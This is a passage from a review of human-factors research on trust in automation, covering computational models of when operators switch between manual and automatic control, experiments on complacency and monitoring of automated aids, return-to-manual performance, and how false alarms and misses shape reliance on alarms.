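They also changed one parameter at a time in the group that heard the informative sound and met manual faults first. These trials show which parts of the model earn the good fit:

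| Change to the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Perfect view of performance (*b*₁ = 1) | 80% |
| Almost no view of performance (*b*₁ = 100) | 35% |
| Trust follows belief at once (*s* = 1) | 77% |
| Trust ignores performance (*s* = 0) | 38% |
| No initial preference (*z* = 0) | 77% |
| No noise | 48% |
| No threshold (*θ* = 0) | 6% |
| High threshold (*θ* = 0.7) | 4% |

The threshold matters most because participants almost always spent either all or none of a trial on automatic control, whereas a model without a threshold has operators switching back and forth within each trial. But a model can match much of this pattern without predicting when people switch. With *s* at 0, the simulated operators soon choose at random, and the model still explains 38%. The full model explains 79%, so the response to changing capability accounts for roughly 41 percentage points, which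 is respectable but less impressive than the total.

The evidence for a delay between belief and trust is weak, since removing the delay from the model lowers its fit by only two percentage points. The model fits slightly better when it assumes that operators perceive performance perfectly than when it uses the value Gao and Lee chose. They rejected the assumption of perfect perception because the plant's display was imperfect.

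The researchers set *b*₁ to 2 for the groups that heard the informative sound and to 10 for the others. In the worked example, the operator would switch away from the faulty controller at step 5 instead of step 3 if *b*₁ were 2, and at step 19 if it were 10. Information that is easy to take in can therefore matter more than the operator's willingness to change their mind.

Gao and Lee chose the parameters to match participants' use of the controller, so participants' ratings of trust and self-confidence provide a somewhat separate test. The correlation between simulated and actual ratings ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 for trust and from 0.47 to 0.86 for self-confidence. The low figure came largely from one person whose self-confidence collapsed when a fault began. The simulated choices also followed an S-shaped curve like the one Lee and Moray found, although Gao and Lee did not build that curve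 into the model.

The data from the orange-juice plant do not test the slow return to a repaired controller. Every trial began in automatic mode, so participants regularly saw how the controller was doing, and Gao and Lee treated its performance as always visible. Only manual control was hidden when not in use. The parameter behind the slow return, *b*₀, improved the fit by 5% in one condition and made no difference in the other three. Gao and Lee simulated hidden automation separately and suggested that it might explain why trust in the pump that Lee and Moray studied did not fully recover after a fault, while people in two other studies returned to automation promptly.

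The model also leaves out the effort of manual work and the consequences of an error, except through their effect on its threshold. It reduces each mode to a single number that the researcher has to supply, and for a complex system that number may be unknown.

### A simulated participant that does the task

Morita and colleagues avoided this last problem by building a simulated participant that performs the line-following task. It runs in ACT-R, a software architecture that simulates human perception, thought and movement with realistic timing. The simulated participant has 11 rules, each taking 50 milliseconds to apply. It finds the vehicle, finds the next bend in the line, and then steers, watches or changes mode.

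Each rule has a utility, *U*, and the simulation tends to choose the rule with the highest one. After a reward *R*, the utility changes as follows:

*U*ₙ = *U*ₙ₋₁ + 0.2 × (*R*ₙ − *U*ₙ₋₁)

In the basic version, a rule's utility starts at 5. It rises to 6 if the vehicle is on the line, which earns a reward of 10, and falls to 4 if the vehicle is off the line, which earns 0. The arithmetic is the same as in the belief equation when *b*₁ is 5.

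The basic version did not behave much like people, so Morita and colleagues made two changes. Pressing keys takes time, so the rules for manual steering apply less often and collect fewer rewards than the rules for watching. The first change corrects this by adding up rewards over elapsed time. The second lets the simulation switch modes only if its utility for the other mode is at least as high as for the current one. Morita and colleagues interpret these two utilities as trust and self-confidence.

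| Version | Variance explained in time on automatic | Variance explained in number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 46% | 43% |
| Gate only | 62% | 61% |
| Rewards added over time only | 79% | 68% |
| Both | 94.5% | 80% |

People used the automation more when manual control got worse, but without the first change, the simulated participants did not. Accounting for time therefore helped more than comparing the two modes directly. The percentages describe averages over the 25 combinations of capability, so they provide little information about individuals and are not comparable with Gao and Lee's. Even the best version switched modes more often than people did.

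A mode's utility changes only while it is in use. When both modes are poor, the current mode's utility soon falls to the other's last value, so the gate keeps opening and the simulation switches often, as people did. If manual steering goes well, the gate stays shut however much the automation has improved. Utilities in the simulation don't drift back to a first impression, so under-use of the automation could last even longer than the 91 steps in the earlier example.

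### Choosing from memory, without trust

Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues left trust out of their model in *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*. They used data from 16 people who searched aerial images for a target. Before each search, participants chose between an automated aid that gave a location immediately but was right only 70% of the time, and a "commander" who was always right but took five seconds. They also saw how old the aid's data were, how many sensors it had, or both, and could learn from this when the aid would fail.

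The model uses instance-based learning, which means it stores each trial as a memory of the situation, the choice and the result. To make a new choice, it averages the results of earlier choices, giving more weight to recent memories and similar situations. It then picks the option with the shorter expected search time.

Blaha and colleagues started the model with three memories: a 3-second search with a correct aid, a 15-second search with a wrong aid, and an 8-second search with the commander. With these times, an aid that is right 70% of the time takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 15 = 6.6 seconds on average, so it is a better choice than the commander even for someone who ignores the information about data and sensors. The commander becomes the better choice if the aid's reliability falls below about 58%.

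When the model chose the aid, the aid was right about as often as when people chose it. With only one piece of information to go on, the model called on the commander needlessly more often than people did. Using only its memories, the model also estimated the aid's reliability to be higher than the true 70%, as participants did on average.

Participants chose between two sources of help, so the experiment cannot show that people choose between automatic and manual control in this way. Morita and colleagues also argue that retrieving memories is too slow for tasks like line following, where the situation changes several times a second. Retrieval seems better suited to an operator who pauses to decide whether to do the next job manually or leave it to the automation.

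Still, the result raises doubts about how much trust adds to the other models. In Gao and Lee's model, trust is a delayed copy of perceived accuracy with some noise, and removing the delay hardly affected the fit. People may well have an attitude of trust that they can report, but a model seems able to explain these data on switching with little more than what people have seen each mode do.

The amount of experience a person has with the automation may also affect how much a fault lowers their trust. In Gao and Lee's model, a given fault has the same effect after five good trials or five hundred, provided trust has reached the same level. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe an alternative by Guo and Yang in which trust is the weighted share of a person's experiences that were good. If a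 person starts with one good and one bad experience in mind, and each failure counts twice as much as a success, a failure after eight successes lowers their trust from 90% to 75%. After 48 successes, it drops only from 98% to 94%.

Guo and Yang's model predicted trust better than Lee and Moray's in the data they used. But it assumes that the person learns the result of every task and that the automation's ability stays constant, so it does not apply to a controller that recovers while the person cannot see its results.

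### Late returns to a recovered robot

*Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) provides better evidence on the slow return. Participants drove a robot through a slalom course and could either let it drive itself or share the steering with it. The researchers made its autonomous navigation unreliable for part of some runs. Participants also had a second task, which gave them a strong reason to use autonomy when it worked.

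*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants took longer to return to autonomy after it had recovered than they had taken to leave it. This fits the case of hidden performance, in which leaving takes three steps and returning takes 91. Someone sharing the steering probably sees little of how the robot would have performed alone.

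A late return to automation can have causes other than missing information. In the worked example, an operator with a manual capability of 0.7 instead of 0.6 leaves the faulty controller after two steps and returns after five, even though they see the repair at once. They have less to gain from automation, so their preference takes longer to pass the threshold. People may also weigh failures more heavily than successes, as in Guo and Yang's model. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could show some participants how the robot would have steered while they were in control. If people return late because they can't see how the automation performs, these participants should return much sooner.

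The robot data also contain many switches that the model can only treat as noise. After each wrong turn, participants heard a message about their errors and penalties. In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues counted 400 switches in the runs where reliability changed, and attributed only 39 of them to this message. The other switches may have been responses to a hard stretch of the course or the demands of the second task.

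Among participants who switched after a warning, those who had let more warnings accumulate trusted the robot less but spent more time in autonomous mode. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people who face repeated failures cannot tell their own errors from the robot's and settle for the easier mode. A simpler explanation is that people who leave an unreliable robot in charge for longer hear more warnings. Either way, trust and reliance moved in opposite directions. A model that calculates reliance as trust minus self-confidence can explain this only if self-confidence fell more than trust did.

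The timing of the fault also mattered, although its effect is unclear. People who left autonomy after a warning reacted most slowly when reliability had dropped near the start. But Kaniarasu and colleagues also say the original analysis found that people left autonomy more slowly when the drop came in the middle. A model with constant parameters would predict neither difference.

If people return to automation late because they cannot see that it has recovered, better information should help. In *Designing Robots for Humans*, Yanco summarises a follow-up experiment from 2013 in which feedback improved participants' choice of mode without changing their trust. The feedback increased their workload and made them switch more often, so Yanco recommends giving it only while the robot is failing. That would help operators switch to manual control, but they also need to know when the automation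 is working again. A single message on recovery might be enough and would add little workload.

Messages from the robot might also affect how soon people delegate again. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), people choose on each trial whether a robot should deliver medicines by itself or under their remote control. After a failure, the robot gives a short explanation, a long one, an apology with a promise, or a denial. Such messages could lead people to delegate sooner without making the robot more reliable, which would shorten under-use of a repaired robot but prolong over-reliance on a faulty one.

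Another remedy is to let the machine propose or make the switch. Chiou and colleagues had 20 people guide a simulated rescue robot. Half of them had sole control over the robot's mode. For the other half, the robot could also change the mode when its progress fell too far behind what a navigation planner expected. Participants' trust and understanding grew with practice, especially when the robot could also change the mode. With this shared control, the operator no longer has to guess whether the automation has recovered, but has to rely on the robot to take over at the right time.

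## Monitoring experiments: whether people check automation they have left in charge

An operator who leaves a pump controller on still has to decide how often to look at the flow gauge. Models of switching leave this decision out because they represent automation only as on or off. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored a pump less when they trusted it more. But operators who distrust a pump may check it more often, control it manually, or do both.

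*The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* (Drzakowski, 2005) separated the decision to use automation from the decision to monitor it in a simulated airport security check. The 253 students looked at X-ray images of luggage and decided whether to search or clear each bag. About 30% of the bags contained a gun or a knife. An automatic weapons detector could scan an image and recommend an answer. It was right 85% of the time for some students and 65% for others.

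At first, students could choose whether to use the detector, which took five seconds per scan in a task that rewarded speed. They seldom used it, which left little monitoring to study, so Drzakowski had the detector scan every bag for 124 students. Her results on monitoring come from this group, and her results on use come from the 129 students who had a choice.

Students who trusted the detector more used it more, whether they rated their trust before or after the task. Their confidence in their own screening made no detectable difference, contrary to the rule that John Lee and Moray had proposed.

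Drzakowski measured monitoring by how often students disagreed with the detector, especially when it was wrong. Students' trust before the task did not reliably predict this, but those who trusted the detector more afterward had disagreed less and caught fewer errors. This is weak evidence that trust makes people check less, because noticing the detector's mistakes may have lowered students' trust.

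Disagreement is also a poor measure of checking. A student may study an image carefully and then agree with the detector because it is right. The image stayed on the screen during the scan and students had nothing else to do, so Drzakowski thinks they searched about as much with the detector as without it. Complacency would have saved them very little effort.

### Three flight tasks at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 participants operate a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and a fuel management task by hand while automation monitored for system malfunctions. The automation missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

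The tasks resemble those of NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, which Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024) describe in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*. People without pilot training can learn the battery easily. In the tracking task, a circle drifts at random and the participant uses a joystick to keep it inside a square. In the fuel task, two tanks drain constantly and some pumps fail, and the participant switches pumps on and off to keep the tanks at a set level. The circle never stops drifting, so a participant who looks away to check the automation is likely to do worse at tracking.

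Parasuraman and colleagues defined reliability as the percentage of malfunctions that the automation detected. Reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose automation kept changing. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability changed.

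The results from participants who only monitored show that the failures were visible and that participants knew what to look for. Those with three tasks missed more failures because they had less attention available for monitoring, or because they focused on the other two tasks.

It is less clear why constant reliability had this effect. The constant condition included automation that was consistently poor, so the effect is hard to explain by people no longer checking automation they believe to be accurate. Perhaps people settle into a routine when automation behaves the same way for long enough, whatever its quality, and a change every ten minutes disrupts that routine. Alternating reliability also gives people regular periods with many failures, which may keep them expecting more.

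### How manual tasks draw attention away

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes such results to competition for attention between manual tasks and the automated one. If participants stop tracking, the circle drifts out of the square within moments, but if they stop watching the automation, usually nothing happens because it handles the next malfunction. Participants therefore tend to shift their attention to the manual work, and each uneventful minute gives them another reason to keep it there.

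People can miss an automation failure because they are looking elsewhere, or because they are looking at it while attending to something else, as Maehigashi, Miwa and colleagues (2012) explain in *Experimental Investigation of Relationship between Complacency and Tendency to Use Automation System*. Duley and colleagues tested the second possibility in 1997 by superimposing the automated task on the manual one, and participants still missed failures. Moving a gauge next to the operator's main display may therefore save the operator some eye movements without making them notice what the gauge shows.

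Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. This fits their explanation, because practice with reliable automation mostly teaches people that neglecting it has no consequences, and a skilled operator with several tasks still can't watch everything at once. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, so adding a second person does not guarantee that someone will check.

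### How often a good observer would look

In 2000, Moray and Inagaki argued that researchers were too quick to infer complacency from missed failures. In their view, someone who misses a failure has been complacent only if they checked the automation less often than an optimal observer would have.

A researcher who sees only detection rates could easily call the wrong operator complacent. Suppose each failure stays visible for ten seconds, and an operator's other tasks make it best to glance at the automation every 30 seconds. An operator who keeps to this schedule will catch only a third of the failures on average, and if there are six failures, has about a 9% chance of missing them all. An operator who looks only once a minute, half as often as they should, will catch a sixth of the failures on average, but has about a one in four chance of catching at least two of the six, which is as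 good as the first operator's average.

This objection limits what the 1993 experiment can show. People with only one task can watch it continuously without neglecting another, so their performance is not a fair standard for people with three. The objection applies less to the difference between constant and changing reliability, because both groups had the same manual tasks. In Bagheri and Jamieson's sampling model of a similar simulation, the best way to divide attention did not depend on the automation's reliability. If the same is true of the 1993 experiment, and the groups detected failures at different rates because one checked the automation more often, at least one group was checking too much or too little.

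### Recording each check

To get around this problem, researchers can record what people look at and compare it with what they would need to see. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) did this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system, whose subsystems normally control oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure automatically. When a fault occurs, an automated aid sounds an alarm, diagnoses the cause and recommends what to do. The operator then orders a repair, which takes a minute and works only if the diagnosis was right.

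The simulation hides each tank level, flow rate and graph until the operator clicks on it, then hides it again after ten seconds. The log of mouse clicks therefore records almost every check. Participants also had to write down one reading every minute and click on a symbol that appeared at unpredictable times, so checking competed with other work.

An operator can rely too much on the aid by assuming that all is well when it gives no alarm, or by accepting its diagnoses without enough checking. Bahner and colleagues measured checking in both situations. When there was no alarm, they counted how many readings participants opened each minute. When the aid gave a diagnosis, they calculated what share of the readings relevant to verifying it a participant had opened before ordering the repair.

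The 23 engineering students in the analysis all learned to diagnose faults by hand before they worked with the aid. In the test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, then missed the tenth and the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. Students opened an average of only 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of them followed the wrong diagnosis. Those who rejected it had already checked more during the first nine faults, opening 89% of the relevant readings compared with 49% for those who followed it.

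That is much better evidence of complacency than a missed failure alone. It does not fully answer Moray and Inagaki's objection, because the researchers set a standard for a complete check but did not calculate how often one was worth the effort. The aid had correctly diagnosed eleven faults before it got one wrong, and a student who had seen this might reasonably check less. But the experimenters had told everyone to cross-check the aid, so those who didn't were at least ignoring their instructions.

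The link between checking and detection was also weaker for silent failures. Students who caught the first fault the automation missed had not checked significantly more than those who overlooked it. With so few students, the experiment may have been too small to show a difference. But when people look and which readings they open might also matter as much as how often they look.

### Training with automation failures

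Bahner and colleagues also tested whether people check automation more after seeing it fail. They warned all the students that the aid could make mistakes, but only half encountered any during training. For those students, the aid missed two of ten faults, and the experimenters made sure they knew about the misses.

| | Warned only | Warned and had seen the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
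| Overlooked the first missed fault in the test | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

Experiencing a failure was far more effective than a warning. The students who had only been warned caught up after the first missed fault in the test, presumably because they had then experienced one. The percentages represent very few people (18% is two out of eleven), but a difference between 80% and 18% is unlikely to be due to chance.

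The training worked only against the kind of failure it included. Students who had seen the aid miss faults checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others and followed the wrong one just as often. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), people who had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not look at the system more while the aid was silent.

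This finding contrasts with Muir and Moray's, in which distrust spread between functions of the same component, perhaps because an alarm is easier to distinguish from a diagnosis than a pump's response is from its display. Training should probably include each important kind of failure, since an operator who has learned that an alarm can miss a fault may still believe whatever it reports. The finding is also consistent with the conclusion that practice doesn't cure complacency. Ordinary practice with good automation includes few failures or none, so it is more like the training of the students who were only warned.

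### Checks that fail to catch the error

People can also make every necessary check and still follow a wrong diagnosis. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested 56 engineering students on a newer version of the life-support simulation, split into four groups of 14. One group diagnosed and repaired all faults by hand. The second had an aid that gave only a diagnosis, the third had one that also recommended actions, and the fourth had one that carried out the actions once the student approved them.

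These students checked much more thoroughly than Bahner's. While the aid was reliable, they opened 93.5% of the readings necessary to verify a diagnosis, and this share did not fall over two hours of work. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential. Their steady rate of necessary checks suggests that they were becoming more efficient, like the people in Bagheri and Jamieson's analysis, although the total number of checks alone would suggest growing complacency.

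The difficulty of a check did affect how much of it students completed. They completed 97.6% of the steps when two readings were enough, but 91.1% for the most complex faults, where they also had to adjust the system and see how it responded. The group whose aid carried out the actions skipped more of these adjustments than the other groups.

When the aid finally made a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students using the aid accepted it. Of these 18, 11 had opened every reading needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Even if all 24 students who rejected the diagnosis had also checked completely, only 69% of those who checked completely would have caught the error. The readings were clear enough to diagnose the fault without an aid, as 13 of the 14 students in the manual group did.

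Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people see the contradictory readings and discount them, while others look at them without taking them in. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who caught the error slowed down, which supports the second explanation. But people who notice a contradiction will naturally stop to think about it, so these students may have slowed down because they caught the error. The finding therefore doesn't show that people would catch more errors if they looked for longer.

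Despite this failure, the students did better with an aid. Over the three blocks in which the aids were available, the aided groups correctly diagnosed almost all of the 18 ordinary faults, while the manual group diagnosed about 91%. With the misdiagnosed fault included, the aided groups' accuracy was roughly 98%. Using the aid was therefore sensible overall, even though it led many students into an error they would probably have avoided on their own. A single such failure could still outweigh the benefit if its consequences were much worse than those of an ordinary mistake.

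### Do people who prefer automation miss its failures?

If the same trust leads people to use automation and to stop checking it, the people who use it most should be the slowest to notice when it fails. Maehigashi and colleagues tested this with 35 students. They first measured each student's preference for automatic control with the line-following task, in which people can switch between steering by hand and letting the computer steer. On average, the students used automatic control 44% of the time.

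The students then had to supervise the automatic steering while searching for the letter L among scrolling Ts. The demanding version of the search had four times as many letters as the easy one. The steering sometimes failed, either suddenly or gradually over 40 seconds, and the students had to take over.

In one of the four conditions, where the search was demanding and the steering failed suddenly, the students who used automatic control more tended to react faster to its failures (correlation of −0.49 between use and reaction time). The correlations in the other three conditions were weaker and not significant, and one was positive.

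Maehigashi and colleagues suggest that people who prefer manual control may avoid automation because they find it hard to monitor. They draw on a study by Rajaonah and others, in which such people found monitoring more demanding and became less vigilant while doing it. Maehigashi's earlier work suggests that people who use automation more respond more to changes in its performance. Both results suggest that people can use automation heavily and still pay attention to it.

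Still, this evidence is weak. Each student had only one sudden failure during the demanding search, so the correlation depends on a single reaction per person. With 35 students, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.7. The differences were also small in practice, since students took over after about a second on average, usually before the vehicle had left the line. If the search and the steering competed for attention, reactions should have been slower during the demanding search than during the easy one, but on average they were not. The two tasks shared one screen, so students may have been able to follow both.

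Questionnaire scores did not identify complacent people in Drzakowski's airport task either. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman had designed the questionnaire to measure a person's potential for complacency by asking about general confidence in technology such as cash machines and aircraft autopilots. Students with high scores trusted the weapons detector slightly more before the task, but not after it, and they disagreed with it just as often as the others. Conscientious students did not catch more of the detector's errors either. The questionnaire was not very reliable and the task lasted only 20 minutes, so this doesn't rule out stable differences between people, but an employer could not use these results to pick out good monitors.

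### Taking over after a failure

An operator who notices a failure still has to do the job by hand. Many researchers expect this to be harder when the automation normally does more of the work. The *degree of automation* is how much of a task a machine performs, from gathering and analysing information to recommending a decision and carrying it out. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and others found that a higher degree of automation reduces workload and improves routine performance, but leaves people less aware of the situation and less able to take over. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

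Manzey and colleagues found some evidence of skill loss when they removed the aids after two hours. Students who had carried out repairs themselves kept the oxygen level in range better than they had at the start, thanks to practice. Those whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse than at the start, but they diagnosed faults as accurately as before. They seem to have lost the benefit of practice only in the part of the job that the automation had done for them.

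Automation that does more can also make people more careful. In an experiment by Lorenz and others (2002), some people used an aid that acted by itself unless they vetoed its plan. They spent more time checking its diagnoses than people who had to carry out an aid's recommendations themselves, and they coped better when it broke down. But they had a fixed period to veto the plan, so they may have had more time to check.

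Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, studied the question with a much larger group of 204 students, using a simulation of air traffic control. The students guided aircraft through a sector and had to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft would come too close. For half the students, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to work out whether they would conflict and intervene if so. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts by itself, sending one of the aircraft 1,000 feet higher.

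Both kinds of automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly over three half-hour sessions and failed on the same six. Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. A 12-second delay could be serious if the aircraft are already close, but in this experiment it seldom seems to have affected whether the student prevented the conflict.

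Students with the lower degree of automation had to keep comparing flight paths, so they were probably more aware of where the aircraft were going. But they also intervened more often when there was no conflict, so some of their speed may have come from being more ready to intervene rather than from better awareness. Griffiths and colleagues did not record where students looked, so they could not tell whether the slower group had checked less.

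#### Trust, workload and fatigue

Every three minutes, the students rated their trust, workload, fatigue and engagement from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues compared each student's ratings before each failure with that student's average, to see whether a change in the student's state predicted how well they would take over.

When a student's workload was one point above their own average, their odds of resolving a missed conflict were lower by a factor of 1.75. An extra point of fatigue lowered the odds by a factor of 1.40, and an extra point of trust raised them by a factor of 1.36. For a student who normally resolves 80% of missed conflicts, the rate would be about 70% with the extra workload, 74% with the extra fatigue and 84% with the extra trust.

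The effect of workload fits the attention account, since a busy person has less attention to spare for the automation. But the effect of trust is the opposite of what a simple theory of complacency predicts. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that people's trust may rise as they learn to predict what the automation will do. Someone who knows which conflicts it tends to highlight could trust it more and also be quicker to suspect that it has missed one. The effect of trust was clearest for the automation that only highlighted aircraft, and was not detectable for the automation that resolved conflicts itself.

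These findings may not be stable. In a 2022 experiment with the higher degree of automation, Griffiths and others found that people took longer to step in when their trust rose, by almost 10 seconds per point among those who already trusted it highly. The new experiment did not replicate this, although it used the same task and the same number of people in that condition. It also found an effect of workload, which the earlier study had not. The students in the new study reported more workload and fatigue, which may explain part of the difference. Until the results agree, a system that used operators' trust ratings to decide when to take over work or hand it back could easily do so at the wrong moment.

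## Alarms and decision aids: how people judge accuracy and when they override

Many automated systems only report what they detect and leave the response to a person. When a pump's fault alarm sounds, for example, the operator has to decide whether to act. Overriding such an aid means ignoring its alarm or stepping in when it is silent. The aid can *miss* a fault or give a *false alarm* when there is none. Measures of reliability combine both errors, but they give the operator different reasons to override.

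### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that an alarm catches 95% of faults and sounds in 5% of normal cases, and that there is a fault in 1% of cases. In 10,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Alarm is silent | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The alarm is right in 9,500 cases, so its reliability is 95%. But only 95 of the 590 alarms are genuine, or about 16%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

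*P*(fault given an alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

This share is the alarm's *positive predictive value*. Its *negative predictive value*, the share of silences that are correct, is 99.95%.

Most of the alarms are false because faults are rare. If 10% of cases were faults, the same alarm would be right 68% of the times it sounded, and if half were, 95%. An engineer who tests it on recordings, half of which contain faults, will therefore get a much better impression of it than the operator who uses it. Overall reliability is also a poor guide to an alarm's value when faults are rare, because even a disconnected alarm would be right 99% of the time.

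Dellinger (2026), in *Flock Cameras Got the Wrong License Plate 71% of the Time*, reports that police in Roseville, California, received 1,427 alerts from automatic licence-plate cameras in 2023 and 2024. In 71% of the alerts about stolen cars or cars used in felonies, the camera had misread the plate. That figure is a share of those alerts, not of all the plates the cameras read, although the headline might suggest otherwise. Very few passing cars are stolen, so even a low rate of misreading can produce more wrong alerts than right ones.

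Wickens and Colcombe explain in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that designers usually set alarms to go off easily, accepting more false alarms because they assume that a miss is worse. In some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts, well over half of the alarms may be false.

An operator who hears that an alarm is "95% accurate" and then finds that five out of six alarms are false may decide that the manufacturer lied, although both figures are correct. By chance, some operators will have an even worse experience. For about 17% of them, the first ten alarms would all be false. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, because anyone who investigates a false alarm finds nothing wrong, while a missed fault may be discovered much later or never.

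It therefore matters which figure people get. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) reviews several experiments on this. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians diagnostic problems and asked how likely a disease was after a positive test. The physicians answered 10% correctly when given probabilities and 46% when given counts of cases like those in the table. In a flight simulation by Bagheri and Jamieson, telling people how often the automation caught malfunctions did not improve their performance. Wang and others instead told users of a combat identification aid how often its warnings were right, and these users relied on it more appropriately than users who did not know. This is the figure users need when a warning appears, but the two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

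### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished between acting when an alarm sounds, which he called *compliance*, and holding back when it is silent, which he called *reliance*. Reliance usually has a wider meaning, so "acting on alarms" and "relying on silence" are clearer terms.

An operator who ignores most of the alarms in the example, but never checks the gauge while the alarm is silent, may be behaving sensibly. Whether to respond to an alarm depends on the costs. Suppose a response costs 5 units. If an ignored fault costs 100 units, ignoring the alarm would cost 16 on average, so the operator should respond even though the alarm is probably false. If an ignored fault costs only 20 units, ignoring the alarm would cost about 3 and is the better choice. Relying on silence costs very little in either case, because a fault is present in only about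 one silence in 1,900.

Schuler pooled published data on how people respond to such aids. People followed alarms without checking more often when a larger share of the alarms was genuine, and they relied on silence more often when it was more often correct. They cross-checked more when the aid was worse. Incorrect silence seemed to affect cross-checking more than false alarms did, but the difference was only marginally significant. In Schuler's own experiments, people also adjusted to the two kinds of error separately. They gave up some accuracy at detecting threats to pay more attention to a tracking task.

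People treat an unreliable alarm differently when they can check whether it is right. Manzey and others (2014) had people run a simulated chemical plant with the same alarm while varying how often faults occurred. As faults became more frequent, the share of alarms that were genuine rose from 10% to 90%, and the share of silences that were correct fell from 98% to 41%. These figures imply that faults made up about 5% of cases at one extreme and 82% at the other. When most alarms were false and people couldn't check them, they ignored many, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. They ignored far fewer when they could check, even if checking took more effort, but started ignoring alarms again when their other task became more demanding.

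Some people follow an imperfect alarm about as often as it is right. This is called probability matching, and it is a poor strategy for anyone with no other evidence. If alarms are right 70% of the time, following all of them gives the correct decision 70% of the time. Following a random 70% of them gives the correct decision only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Overriding some alarms helps only if people have some way to tell which ones are false.

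### Aids that miss faults and aids that cry wolf

If the two behaviours are separate, false alarms should make people slower to act on alarms, and misses should make them less willing to rely on silence. Dixon and Wickens found roughly this pattern in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006). Participants flew a simulated drone while an aid monitored the system for failures. There were ten failures, and the experimenters added either five false alarms or five misses. False alarms made participants worse at monitoring the gauges. Misses made them worse at their other tasks, presumably because they had to keep looking at the gauges.

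In 2007, the same researchers and McCarley got a less clear-cut result, which suggests that false alarms do more damage than misses. One aid gave no false alarms but caught only 20% of the failures, and the other caught every failure but sounded in 80% of the normal cases. Misses affected only people's reliance on silence. False alarms affected both that reliance and people's response to alarms, and people who got them did worse at tracking than people with no aid at all.

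However, false alarms may have done more damage because people noticed them more. Jackson, Sato and colleagues tested this in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (2026). They had 68 people monitor drones with a collision avoidance aid that was prone either to misses or to false alarms, and made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Participants acted on alarms more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms. But the errors reduced trust by similar amounts in both groups.

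The separate effects therefore don't depend on one error being more noticeable. The study also shows why a single trust rating poorly predicts overriding, since two people can distrust an aid equally and override it in opposite situations. It doesn't quite settle whether false alarms also weaken reliance on silence, because people can rely on silence more with one faulty aid than with another and still rely on it less than they would with a perfect aid.

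Wickens and Colcombe found an advantage for an aid that gave many false alarms. Student pilots did a tracking task while a display warned them of nearby aircraft. In both experiments the display was right in 75% of the 80 cases, but the first had ten misses and ten false alarms, while the second had four misses and sixteen false alarms. The pilots in the second experiment complied less with the warnings, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better. They could ignore the display while it was silent, because silence was correct 82% of the time, up from 71% in the first experiment. Responding more slowly to warnings may also have helped, since it is easier to see whether two aircraft will conflict as they get closer.

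Differences between the aids may explain why this result seems to contradict the harm from false alarms in 2007. The 2007 aid's alarms were right about 56% of the time, compared with 72% for the second aid in the pilots' task. A designer can probably accept more false alarms to reduce misses up to a point, after which the interruptions burden people more than the extra vigilance would. We can infer little from these experiments about where that point lies in practice, because more than half of the cases in the pilots' task were real conflicts. If only 1% were, about 2% of the second aid's warnings would be right.

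An aid can also give graded warnings that reflect its level of certainty. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, one version had a middle level of warning for aircraft that would pass close to the limit. Pilots using it responded faster when tracking was easy and slower when tracking was hard, with no overall benefit. An older experiment by Sorkin and others found nearly the reverse, as graded warnings helped only when tracking was hard. It had just six participants, although each completed about 8,000 trials.

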